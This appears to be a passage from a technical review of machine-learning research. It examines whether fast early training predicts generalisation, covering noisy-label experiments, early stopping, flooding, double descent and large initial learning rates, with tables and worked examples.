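Lotfi and colleagues therefore reject the general claim that models which train faster have a higher marginal likelihood. They propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the losses on the first examples. In the table, dropping the first two losses moves the late model from last place to first. In their experiments, the conditional version correlated with generalisation over a range of data sizes, but the full version did not. The full version's correlation could even be negative across trained network architectures.

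The end of the learning curve, when the model has already seen most of its examples, best predicts performance on new data. This is a problem for the hypothesis that strong early pull towards correct labels improves generalisation, because a model can learn quickly at first and still do poorly later in training.

### Counting steps in 2,187 networks

The largest comparison of training speed in steps found the opposite relationship. For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three values for each of seven settings, or 2,187 combinations. The settings included dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. Each network trained until its loss reached about 0.01, and by then nearly all of them had more than 99% training accuracy.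 This common stopping point matters because the faster networks would have reached a lower training loss if all had trained for the same number of steps. Jiang and colleagues found that this loss can itself be a good predictor of generalisation.

They then compared pairs of networks to see whether the one that took more steps also had the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in which it did, minus the share in which it did not. If fast fitting goes with good generalisation, τ should be positive. For the number of steps to reach a loss of 0.1, τ was −0.264, so the slower network had the smaller gap in about 63% of pairs. For the steps from 0.1 to 0.01, τ was −0.088, so speed in this later phase had almost no link with generalisation.

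A τ over all pairs can mislead if one setting dominates. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed it within groups of three networks that differed in only one setting:

| Setting that varied | τ for steps to loss 0.1 | τ for steps from 0.1 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.861 | −0.069 |
| Batch size | −0.664 | −0.151 |
| Weight decay | −0.628 | −0.046 |
| Learning rate | −0.255 | −0.014 |
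| Optimiser | −0.030 | 0.072 |
| Width | 0.043 | −0.021 |
| Depth | 0.440 | 0.114 |
| Average | −0.279 | −0.016 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficulty early in optimisation benefits the final generalisation. The table is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. More dropout makes the training set harder to fit and also makes individual images harder to memorise, so dropout could produce the −0.861 even if slow fitting itself has no effect on generalisation. Measuring speed in epochs rather than steps might also have changed the batch-size number. An epoch takes 1,563 steps with batches of 32 and 391 with batches of 128, so a small-batch network can need more steps while making fewer passes over the data.

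To look for links that survive such common causes, Jiang and colleagues asked how much a measure helps predict which of two networks generalises better when up to two of their settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 0.1 scored 0.0134, and a random measure scored 0.0001. The best measure, how much the trained weights can be disturbed before the training error rises to 10%, scored 0.0544. Early speed therefore added some information beyond the settings, but not much.

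Averages over many settings also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports 1.6 million ranking comparisons of 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues. Each measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction. The depth row above shows how this can happen. Deeper networks nearly always had the smaller gap, and quicker networks generalised better when depth varied, but slower ones did when dropout, batch size or weight decay varied.

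### Why the choice of networks matters

The kernel model shows how all of these results can be true together. In the earlier example, the true pattern had eigenvalue 1 and the noise 0.01, and the model had fitted 4.5% of the noise by the time it had fitted 99% of the pattern. A second model, with eigenvalues 4 and 0.01, fits 99% of the pattern four times as fast and has fitted only 1.1% of the noise by then, so it is both faster and better. A third, with eigenvalues 4 and 0.4, fits the pattern as fast as the second but has fitted 37% of the noise by the same point.

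Comparing the first two models suggests that faster training helps generalisation, while comparing the first and third suggests that it hurts. The faster model has the stronger pull toward the pattern in both comparisons, but the ratio of the pulls rises in one and falls in the other. A correlation across architectures can make training speed useful for choosing among them, but it isn't evidence that speeding up one of them would improve it.

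The data can also cause both fast fitting and good generalisation. Networks quickly fit clean labels that follow a simple pattern and generalise easily from them, but they fit random labels slowly and can't generalise from them. A scatter plot of both kinds of run will show a strong relationship between speed and generalisation, mostly because the labels differ. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues warn against comparing networks trained with different proportions of random labels.

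### When finding the rule speeds up the fit

Repeated runs of one architecture on one task avoid most of these differences. In *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) trained networks on sequences of eleven digits. The first digit points to one of the other ten, and in the basic task the answer is the digit it points to. In harder versions, the network has to add that digit to several of its neighbours and give the last digit of the sum.

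With two neighbours and 300,000 training examples, some fully connected networks learned quickly and generalised well. Others also reached 100% training accuracy, but they learned slowly and did not generalise well. MLP-Mixers, a more recent architecture, split in the same way with five neighbours and five million examples. Zhang and colleagues found that the internal representations of two fast learners were more alike than those of a fast and a slow learner, even on the slow learner's own training data. The fast learners may have found similar solutions that the slow ones did not.

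This is the most favourable evidence so far for a link between speed and generalisation, because architecture and task difficulty can't explain it. But the causation could easily run the other way. With two neighbours, the answer depends only on the pointer and three digits, so there are 10,000 combinations. A network that has learned which digits matter has far less to fit than one that memorises 300,000 sequences. It would then fit quickly because it had found the rule, and making a memorising network fit faster would only make it memorise faster. Zhang and colleagues leave open what makes a run fast or slow.

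*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (Lee and No, 2026) gives direct evidence that learning a rule helps networks fit their training data faster. Lee and No trained small Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to compare two five-letter DNA strings by filling in a 6 × 6 table of alignment scores. An answer counted as correct only if the whole table was right. They varied the number of training examples from 200 to 100,000 and recorded how many updates the networks took to reach given accuracies on the training and validation sets.

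Around the dataset size where the networks first began to generalise, adding examples reduced the number of updates needed to reach 98% training accuracy, even though more examples should take longer to memorise. To find out why, So and colleagues added four random bits to the end of each table. The networks could only memorise these bits, since no rule predicts them. With larger datasets, the networks fitted the 36-entry table before the four bits. Early in training, the gap between training accuracy on the table and on the bits roughly matched validation accuracy. Part of the early progress on the training set therefore came from learning the rule, and the rest looked like memorisation.

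Beyond an intermediate size, however, more data slowed both fitting and generalising, as training and validation accuracy took longer to reach the same threshold. The title therefore describes two different ranges of dataset size. The averages leave out runs that never reached the threshold, which if anything makes the slowdown look smaller than it was. The task also matters, since networks learning three-digit multiplication got faster with more data and then levelled off. The study measures how soon networks generalise, not how well they do in the end.

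### Easy tasks and early clues

So and colleagues also tested task difficulty with cellular automata, in which each cell of a row becomes 0 or 1 depending on its own previous state and those of its two neighbours. The networks got a row of 20 cells and had to write out the next eight rows. They learned Rule 110 quickly, learned Rule 90 more slowly as the dataset grew, and rarely generalised on Rule 150. The three tasks had identical starting rows, output lengths and training settings, so the difference in speed comes from the rules.

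Under Rule 110, a network can do slightly better than guessing before it has used all three cells. Under Rule 90, a new cell is 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, so knowing only one neighbour doesn't help if every cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1. To change this, So and colleagues trained networks on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones. If 70% of cells are 1 and the left neighbour is 1, the new cell is 1 only about 30% of the time, so a single neighbour becomes a useful clue. When the dataset was large, networks trained on these rows needed far fewer updates to reach 98% accuracy on an unchanged validation set of evenly mixed rows.

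Small random datasets contain accidental clues of the same kind, which fade as the dataset grows. In a matched comparison with 2,000 examples, removing the one-neighbour clue from the first step made networks slower to fit the training set on average. This may explain the slowdown for Rule 90. It is less clear what happened in the alignment task, because So and colleagues didn't measure such clues there.

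Unlike the comparisons above, the biased-row experiment is an intervention. It supports a version of the early-pull idea, that an easy, partly correct signal early in training can help a network find the full rule. But the help came from the content of the examples, and a stronger push toward the same labels might not have had the same effect. The signal also happened to point toward the right rule.

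### Agreement, label quality and fragile measures

Other researchers try to predict generalisation during training without using speed. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, build on the idea of coherent gradients. Comparing the gradients of every pair of examples takes a lot of computation, so for each example they instead compute the cosine similarity between the negative gradient of its loss and the weights of the network's last layer. Gradient-weight alignment is the mean of these similarities divided by a term that grows when a few examples have extreme values.

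One method uses the peak of this score to decide when to stop training. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer had 81.57% test accuracy at the peak, against 81.10% when a validation set of 10% chose the stopping point. With 17% of labels wrong, the figures were 75.70% and 75.23%. Both gains are only 0.47 percentage points, and repeat runs of the same set-up differed by up to about one point. Part of the difference could also come from the amount of training data, because this method trains on all the labelled data while the validation method holds some out.

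Hölzl and colleagues also found a strong correlation between a network's highest average alignment and its test accuracy, across networks trained on versions of CIFAR-10 with different amounts of label noise. Wrong labels produce gradients that conflict with the others and also lower test accuracy, so differences in label noise alone could explain the correlation. Nearly all the images with negative alignment in the noisy dataset had wrong labels, which supports this explanation. Alignment is therefore useful for finding bad labels, but the correlation is weak evidence that raising alignment would improve a network trained on fixed data.

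*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) argues that many measures of generalisation are fragile, meaning that they change a lot under small changes in training that barely affect test error. Its main example is the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along the routes from a network's input to its output. For a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, switching from SGD to the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate reduced the path norm from around 10⁵ to around 0.1, and lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it again, while test error hardly changed.

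The study did not audit training speed, but one of its experiments is relevant. The ResNet-50 first reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 epochs with SGD and about 114 with Adam, yet it generalised similarly with both. These figures measure only when each network finished fitting the data, and the one that finished later may not have been slower early in training.

Zhang and Louis do find one measure that tracks generalisation, a bound based on the marginal likelihood of an infinitely wide version of the network. It ranks MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and rises smoothly as they corrupt more labels. This partly supports the theory behind the link Lyle and colleagues drew, at least for comparisons between datasets. But the bound doesn't depend on the optimiser or the learning rate, so for a given architecture and dataset it has the same value whether the early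 pull is strong or weak.

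## Early-stopping experiments, with and without wrong labels

Experiments with wrong labels can separate the early part of training from the late part, which comparisons between finished networks can't do. This is because an experimenter who corrupts some of the labels can follow the clean and mislabelled examples separately through a single run. Much of the belief in a good early phase comes from such experiments.

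### True labels first, wrong labels later

Researchers usually trace the idea to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). In that paper, Arpit and colleagues found that validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set well, and conjectured that networks learn the clean pattern first. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin point out that this left the cause unexplained.

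Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. For the mislabelled images, they counted how often the network gave the true class, the wrong class on the label, or some other class. Early in training it gave the true class for many of them, so it could still classify a dog labelled "ship" as a dog. Later it memorised the wrong labels.

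They also proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two phases. In their model, the inputs come from two clouds of points centred at v and −v, and a random label replaces the true one with probability Δ. Each example adds to the gradient its input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. At the start, these differences are about the same size for every example and most labels are right, so the gradient points roughly along v. As the classifier improves, the differences shrink on the clean examples and grow on the mislabelled ones, and the gradient turns toward directions unrelated to v. When there are nearly as many input dimensions as examples, these directions are enough to fit every wrong label.

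In the theorem, the early phase lasts for a number of steps at least proportional to 1/η, so a smaller learning rate η lengthens this phase, as under gradient flow. Fitting correct labels before wrong ones doesn't depend on feature learning. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin found the same fall and rise in test error when they trained kernel machines, whose features are fixed, to tell handwritten 7s from 9s with 40% of the labels flipped.

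### How clean examples cancel the noisy ones

Their explanation starts from the gradient of a single example, which for two classes is

(f − y) × ∇h

Here f is the predicted probability of class 1, y is the label (0 or 1), and ∇h is the gradient of the network's raw output, before it is converted to a probability. ∇h depends on the image but not its label, and similar images have similar ∇h. Flipping the label changes the sign of (f − y), so a mislabelled 7 pushes the weights in almost the opposite direction from a correctly labelled one.

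Suppose ten images of a 7 all have the same ∇h, but six are correctly labelled "7" and four are labelled "9". An untrained network gives each image a probability of 0.5 of being a 7, so each pushes with strength 0.5. The correct labels push toward "7" with a total strength of 3, and the wrong ones push in the opposite direction with a total of 2. The net push toward "7" is 1, compared with 5 if all ten labels were correct. The wrong labels make the step a fifth as long without changing its direction. In general, if a share δ of the labels is wrong, the first steps are the same as on clean data with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − 2δ.

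These steps make the network fit the clean images better and the wrong labels worse. Once it gives each image a probability of 0.6 of being a 7, the six correct labels push that probability up with a strength of 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, and the four wrong ones push it down with 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the two cancel. If the images were identical, training would stop there. Real images differ, and these differences now make up most of the remaining gradient. The network can use them to fit the wrong labels one at a time.

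Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin checked this on the 7s and 9s with a fully connected network. At first, the summed gradient of the clean images was about 1.5 times as long as that of the mislabelled ones. This matches the ratio of clean to mislabelled images if 40% of the labels are wrong, as the captions state, though the appendix gives 30%. The gradient ratio fell to about 1 at or before the point of lowest test error. Meanwhile, the error on the mislabelled training images rose from 50% toward 100% before it started to fall. The pattern held for layers of 32 to 2,048 units.

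With ten classes, the clean examples have a much bigger lead. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so a correct label pushes on the true class's output unit with strength 0.9 and a wrong one with strength 0.1. When 40% of the labels are wrong, the combined push from the correct labels is 13.5 times as strong as that from the wrong ones. A small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 at this noise level also fitted the clean examples first, and its test error rose later.

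The proof assumes a very wide network in which ∇h stays constant, and that the summed noisy gradient stays exactly opposite to the clean one until the early phase ends. Both are idealisations, but the measurements agree with the account reasonably well. The account is only partly encouraging for the hypothesis about early pull. The pull is toward correct labels because most labels are correct, but, as with coherent gradients, a higher learning rate wouldn't change the ratio of the clean gradient to the noisy one.

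### Holding on to the early phase

If the damage happens when the clean gradients fade, one could try to keep them from fading. The early-learning regularisation of Liu, Razavian and colleagues does this by adding a term to the usual loss for each example:

λ log(1 − p · t)

Here p is the network's current list of class probabilities for an example, t is a running average of its earlier probabilities for the same example, and λ sets the term's strength. The term gets smaller as p and t agree more, so it pulls the network toward its earlier predictions.

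Suppose a two-class example has p = t = 0.9 for its true class. If its label is correct, the ordinary loss pushes the true class's output up with a strength of only 0.1, because the network has nearly fitted the label. If its label is wrong, the loss pushes that output down with a strength of 0.9. With λ = 3, the extra term adds an upward push of 1.2 in both cases, so the net push is upward, with a strength of 1.3 for the correct label and 0.3 for the wrong one.

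On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, this raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-34 from 81.9% to 89.2%. With 80% flipped, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 73.9%. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. That dataset contains a million product photographs labelled from the surrounding text on shopping sites, and an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong.

This is an intervention, and it is good evidence that late memorisation reduces accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about the strength of the early pull, because the method mostly acts after the network has formed its first predictions. It also relies on those predictions being right, since the running average would hold the network to wrong ones too.

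Flooding acts even later. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, replaced the training loss J with

|J − b| + b

where b is a small positive number, the flood level. As long as J is above b, nothing changes. When J falls below b, the sign of the gradient flips and the next step goes uphill, so the loss hovers around b for the rest of training. The network can still classify every training example correctly at this loss, and at the flood levels that worked best on validation data, it often did.

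They tested it first on three artificial two-class problems with small training sets and 10% of the labels flipped. The figures are test accuracies, averaged over ten trials:

| Problem | Ordinary training | Early stopping | Flooding | Flooding and early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 78.4% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| Spiral | 82.4% | 84.5% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| Sinusoid | 78.5% | 83.9% | 85.8% | 85.1% |

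Flooding beat early stopping on all three, and combining the two added little. On standard image datasets without added noise, the results were more mixed. Flooding raised a ResNet-44's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.05% to 89.61% when training also used randomly altered copies of the images and a falling learning rate, but without these, accuracy fell from 75.38% to 75.31%. The paper gives no error bars for the image results, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller differences are meaningful.

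Training with flooding is identical to ordinary training until the loss of some mini-batch first drops below the flood level b. Any gain from flooding therefore comes from the late phase, since the early pull is unchanged. Ishida and colleagues suggest that the network drifts at constant loss until it reaches a flatter region, and they observed the test loss become flatter during this period. That is a correlation, though, and they didn't test the explanation separately.

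### A task where wrong labels come first

Networks can also fit wrong labels before correct ones, reversing the usual order. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The training set was half of the 12,769 possible pairs. They replaced a share of its answers with random wrong ones and used the whole training set at every step. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. The lead was modest, but it appeared with several optimisers and was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

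Liu and Lu measured how much a step lowers the loss per example in the correctly labelled and mislabelled groups, and found a bigger drop for the mislabelled examples at the very start. They attributed this to the mislabelled group being smaller. Size can't be the whole reason, because the gradients of the two groups partly oppose each other, and the same opposition spread over fewer examples should reduce the drop for each of them more.

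A likelier explanation is the task itself. Two clean examples that share a number always pull toward different answers, because their other numbers differ and so do their sums. Mislabelled examples that share a number sometimes have the same answer by chance. The competition among clean examples increases as the clean group grows, which would also fit the larger lead at low noise. In terms of Chatterjee's coherent gradients, the examples' gradients don't initially reinforce one another in favour of the rule.

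The second test, on MNIST, is much less convincing. Liu and Lu trained a three-layer network with 5% of the labels wrong. After one epoch, which is a single step in full-batch training, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct ones. A network that had fitted none of the wrong labels would score almost the same. If it gave the true digit 2.86% of the time, it would give one of the nine other digits 97.14% of the time, and a random wrong label would match that digit one time in nine, for an overall match rate of 10.8%. By the second epoch, the network matched 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong ones, compared with 6.0% from the same calculation. These results look like a bad first step followed by ordinary learning, with hardly any memorisation in either epoch.

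The reversal is well supported for modular addition with full-batch training, but has little support beyond that setting. Liu and Lu expect it to weaken or disappear with small batches, since a step that helps the network memorise the wrong labels in one batch doesn't help it memorise those in the next.

The order of fitting also didn't determine final test accuracy. Among networks large enough to fit every label, wider ones generally had equal or better test accuracy. In networks that learn modular addition, the weights of each hidden unit tend to rise and fall like a wave as the input number increases. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, even for networks trained with 80% wrong labels. The networks had learned the rule, but the weights that memorised the wrong labels obscured it. Filtering had a similar but weaker effect on a small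 Transformer, raising its test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cutting its accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%. The method works only if one knows in advance that the rule is periodic.

### Large networks that gain nothing from stopping

Ordinary image classifiers pose the more serious challenge to early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's cats-and-dogs experiment, with the 1,400 randomly labelled automobiles, used networks ranging from one that trained only its last layer on fixed random features to residual networks with a nominal depth of 28 layers. They trained each network at three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 weights per training image, for 1,500 epochs at a constant learning rate. Most curves average about 30 runs.

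The error of the fixed-feature and two-layer networks on new cats and dogs fell, then rose as they memorised the automobiles, as the textbook account predicts. The larger and deeper networks showed almost no such rise. Their lowest test error came after they had fitted every automobile, and further training barely changed it.

To test the result, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová switched to the logistic loss with altered images and a falling learning rate, changed the optimiser and the batch size, and varied the share of random labels up to 80%. The error still levelled off near its lowest value, although that level varied a good deal between conditions. Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network might memorise them without affecting anything else. The researchers therefore put the random labels on cats and dogs instead. The larger, deeper networks again did best after memorising,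 though some then got worse.

The training loss was still above zero at the end of the runs, so the experiments don't show what complete interpolation would do. With two classes, half of the random labels on cats and dogs are correct by chance, so 20% random labels means about 10% wrong labels. In the ten-class experiment of Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, 40% of the labels were wrong and the test error of a ResNet did rise. The two studies differ in the number of classes, the noise and the training settings, and nobody has yet worked out which of these matters.

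Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also found a solvable model in which fitting every wrong label is optimal. The inputs are random points in many dimensions, a fraction ε of the labels are coin flips, and the rest follow a linear rule. For a broad family of kernels, the similarity between two examples splits into two parts. The shared part, of strength μ₁², measures how closely the two inputs point in the same direction. The private part, of strength μ⋆², is in effect each example's similarity to itself alone, like the private features in Chatterjee and Zielinski's six-weight model.

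The shared part learns the rule. The private part lets the model fit any label but contributes nothing to its predictions on new inputs. After complete training, the model fits every label exactly, yet its predictions on new inputs match those of ridge regression on the shared part with a penalty of b = μ⋆²/μ₁². The private part therefore acts as a built-in penalty, like the many weak directions in the problem that Wu and colleagues constructed, and it absorbs the noise.

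The best penalty for this task turns out to be

b = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

which is 0.94 for 10% random labels, 1.45 for 20% and 5.28 for 50%. It doesn't depend on the number of examples. With 20% random labels, there are three cases:

| Kernel | Built-in penalty b | Best time to stop | Test error after complete training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-dominated | Below 1.45 | Before interpolation | Higher than at the best stopping time |
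| Optimal | 1.45 | Never | Lowest for any kernel in the family at any time |
| Fact-dominated | Above 1.45 | Never | Lowest of its own run, but higher than for the optimal kernel |

A rule-dominated kernel has too weak a penalty, and early stopping makes up for some, but never all, of the shortfall. A fact-dominated kernel already has too strong a penalty, so stopping early would make matters worse. A run that never benefits from early stopping is therefore not necessarily a good run.

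The benefit of early stopping in the model can be small. For a kernel with b = 1.89, stopping early helps only if more than 26% of the labels are random, and the contours Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot for the benefit range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. They also trained kernels on real images of cats, dogs and automobiles, and found that late training did harm in some runs but not others. The theory assumes that the direction of the rule has no special relation to the directions in which the inputs vary most, which isn't true of real images.

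Two 2025 analyses, by Han and colleagues and by Montanari and Urbani, followed shallow networks whose features change during training. According to Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, both found that fitting the noisy labels eventually harms generalisation, so stopping early is better. This is consistent with the experiments, where the two-layer network also got worse late in training. But the theory for fixed kernels can't explain how a deep network comes to have features that behave like the optimal kernel, and the theory for networks that learn features covers only shallow ones. Whether depth, size or some combination removes the harm is an open question.

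### When test error falls a second time

Stopping when test error first rises is sometimes a mistake, because the error can fall again with further training, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues observed it in image classifiers trained on noisy labels and suggested that training longer works like using a bigger model. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, instead attribute it to different parts of a model learning at different speeds. Each part has its own best stopping time, and the total error is the sum of the parts' errors.

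The gradient-flow formulas show how this works. Suppose that a linear model has a fast part with λ = 1 and a slow part with λ = 0.01, and that each has 2 units of signal to learn and 1 unit of noise to absorb. The error from either part starts at 2, falls to 0.67 and then climbs to 1. The fast part reaches its minimum at t = 1.1 and the slow part at t = 110. The total error therefore moves as follows:

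| Time t | Error of fast part | Error of slow part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.85 | 2.81 |
| 110 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Complete training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A rule that stops training when the error first rises keeps a model with an error of 2.62 and misses the later one with an error of 1.67. Training longer gives the lower error, but by t = 110 the fast part has fitted all of its noise. If the slow part's step size were 100 times as large, both parts would reach their minimum at t = 1.1, the total error would be 1.33, and there would be no second descent.

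Heckel and Yilmaz proved a version of this for linear regression with many more examples than features. They then trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise. Measurements at the start of training suggested that the final layer would learn much faster than the convolutional layers. Giving the final layer a smaller step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In a ResNet-18, the later layers seemed to learn faster than the early ones, and using a smaller step size for the later half also removed the double descent.

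Heckel and Yilmaz improved the best early-stopped network by slowing down its fastest part, so the balance between layers mattered more than how quickly the whole network moved toward its labels. In the linear model, speeding up the slow part would have the same effect.

In grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022 for small arithmetic tasks, a network reaches near-perfect training accuracy long before its test accuracy improves. The original tasks had no wrong labels. Grokking therefore makes it harder to claim that a strong early pull toward correct labels is enough for good generalisation, since these networks fit correct labels quickly but still do badly on new examples for a long time.

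Liu and Lu saw the same delay with noisy labels in modular addition, over runs of 200,000 epochs. Networks with fewer wrong labels improved sooner. Stronger weight decay also led to earlier improvement with AdamW and Muon, but not clearly with Adam. Plain gradient descent generalised noticeably at only one of the settings they tried, and its test accuracy was still low and rising when the run ended. An early-stopping rule that waits a few hundred epochs for progress could easily stop such a run after the network has memorised the training set but before it generalises much.

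Delayed improvement doesn't always need feature learning. In the kernel model of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, starting from large random coefficients can also make the test error keep falling after the model has fitted the random labels, because the random starting function takes time to fade from the predictions. In one of their simulations, the test error then rose substantially, so the best time to stop was after the late improvement but before the end of the run.

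### Choosing where to stop

Early stopping can use either the loss or the accuracy on the validation set, and the two can lead to different stopping points. Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 validation examples right with a loss of 0.1 each, and 10 wrong with a loss of 1 each, for an average loss of 0.19. If further training lowers the loss on the right answers to 0.05 and raises it on the wrong ones to 3, the average rises to 0.345 while the accuracy stays at 90%. The higher loss would be a reason to stop, even though the accuracy hasn't changed.

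Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared such signals on 26 small tabular datasets and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200. They trained networks with three losses and used the validation set in two ways. In the first, they trained for the full length and then picked the saved version of the network with the best validation score. In the second, they stopped training once the score had not improved for a set number of epochs, a rule known as patience. For each method, they measured how far the chosen network's test performance fell short of the best seen at any point in the full run.

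No validation signal was best in every condition. When training ran to the end, picking the network by the target measure, such as accuracy, often did as well as or better than picking it by a validation loss. When the same signal also decided when to stop, the ranking changed, and accuracy-like measures could leave a larger gap to the best test score. Using the training loss as the validation signal helped only under some conditions. All the gaps are probably slightly overstated, because the best of many test scores is partly luck.

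The two methods differ most when test performance improves late. Training to the end and then picking the best saved network can still find the second descent, or the late jump in grokking, if the run is long enough. A patience rule may stop training before it reaches the best network. Running to the end takes more computing time, but it removes the need to know beforehand whether the network will get worse with more training.

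## Experiments with a large initial learning rate

A network that starts with a large learning rate usually fits its training data more slowly at first but often generalises better in the end. Li and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 2019. They trained a WideResNet, an image classifier with extra-wide layers, on CIFAR-10 twice, with initial learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. They ran each for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value at epochs 60, 120 and 150.

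Until epoch 60, the network with an initial learning rate of 0.01 had higher training and validation accuracy than the one that started at 0.1. When the rates then dropped, the accuracy of the 0.1 network jumped on both sets and overtook that of the other. It finished with 90.41% validation accuracy, compared with 84.93% for the network that started at 0.01.

If early pull is measured by training accuracy over the first 60 epochs, the network with the stronger pull generalised worse, by about 5.5 percentage points. The two runs differed only in their learning rates, so this comparison is cleaner than most comparisons between finished networks. It rules out the simple claim that fitting faster at the start leads to better generalisation, at least when the learning rate sets the speed.

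### Learning order

Li and colleagues proposed that the two rates make a network learn the same patterns in a different order. They built an artificial two-class dataset with two kinds of pattern. The first is easy to fit, because a straight boundary separates the classes, but it is so noisy that a network needs many examples to place the boundary well. The second is hard to fit but easy to generalise from. It has three points in a row, with the middle one in a different class from the outer two. No straight boundary can separate the classes, but a network with a hidden layer can memorise the points from a few examples.

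In the informal version of the result, 20% of the N training examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% contain only the three-point pattern, and 60% contain both. A network with a small learning rate quickly memorises the three points. It then classifies the 60% with both patterns correctly without using the noisy pattern, so the gradients from those examples shrink to almost nothing. That leaves only the 0.2N examples with the noisy pattern alone from which to learn that pattern.

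With a large rate, the noise in the updates keeps changing which hidden units respond to which inputs. The three-point pattern needs a precise arrangement of units, so the network can't learn it yet. It first learns the noisy pattern, from all 0.8N examples that contain it. Annealing then reduces the noise, and the network learns the three-point pattern from the 0.2N examples that contain only that pattern. If the error on the noisy pattern falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, learning it from 0.8N examples instead of 0.2N halves the error.

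This account also explains the plateau before annealing. The network can only guess on the 20% of examples that have only the three-point pattern, so its average loss on them is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The average training loss therefore can't fall below about 0.14 until the learning rate drops, however well the network has learned everything else.

Li and colleagues' theorem covers a more extreme case than the 20/20/60 split. Examples with only the noisy pattern are rare, with about half as many as the pattern has dimensions, too few to locate the boundary. For instance, with 100 training examples per dimension, they make up 0.5% of the data. The small-rate network then misclassifies a constant fraction of such examples at test time. The large-rate network's error is about ten times lower, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since these examples are just as rare in the test set, both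 networks could still have a low overall error.

The proof also simplifies training by replacing mini-batch noise with random noise of equal size in every direction, keeping the output layer fixed, and assuming a very wide hidden layer. It requires a non-convex loss, because if the loss had a single minimum, both networks would end up there and the order of learning wouldn't matter.

### The patch experiment

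To test whether the learning rate can change the order in which a real image classifier learns features, Li and colleagues added a small patch of 7 × 7 pixels to CIFAR-10 images. Each class had its own patch, but all ten were slight variations on one random pattern, so a network could memorise them but not easily separate them. The patch is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In each epoch, about 20% of the images had no patch, 16% had only a patch on an empty background, and 64% had both a picture and a patch.

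One network started at a rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30. Another trained at 0.004 throughout. A third also trained at 0.004, but with random noise added to the inputs of its activation functions until epoch 30. After 60 epochs, their validation accuracies were:

| Training | Images with and without patches | Ordinary images only |
|---|---|---|
| Large rate, then annealed | 95.35% | 87.61% |
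| Small rate | 92.83% | 69.89% |
| Small rate with early noise | 94.43% | 81.36% |

The small-rate network learned the patch almost immediately, while the other two learned it only after epoch 30. The small-rate network did only slightly worse than the large-rate one on validation images that had patches like those in the training set, but almost 18 points worse on ordinary images.

Li and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 without patches. With all 50,000 images, the small learning rate gave about 83% accuracy and the large rate about 90%. With only 10,000 images, the figures were 65% and 76%. The small-rate network in the patch experiment reached 70%, little better than if it had seen only the 10,000 images that never had a patch. The patch lowered the large-rate network's accuracy by only two or three points.

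This is good evidence that a fast early fit can do harm when it comes from learning a shortcut. It is weaker evidence about ordinary image data. Li and colleagues had to tune the strength of the patch, because otherwise both networks might have ignored it or both might have overfitted to it. The network trained with the large rate also scored 11 points higher on the 10,000 images with no patches. Learning order could explain that gap only if natural images contain similar patterns, and the patch experiment doesn't test whether they do.

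### How large the rate should be

Common advice is to start with a learning rate too high for training to converge but too low for it to diverge. This range is wide. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) tested how much of it helps.

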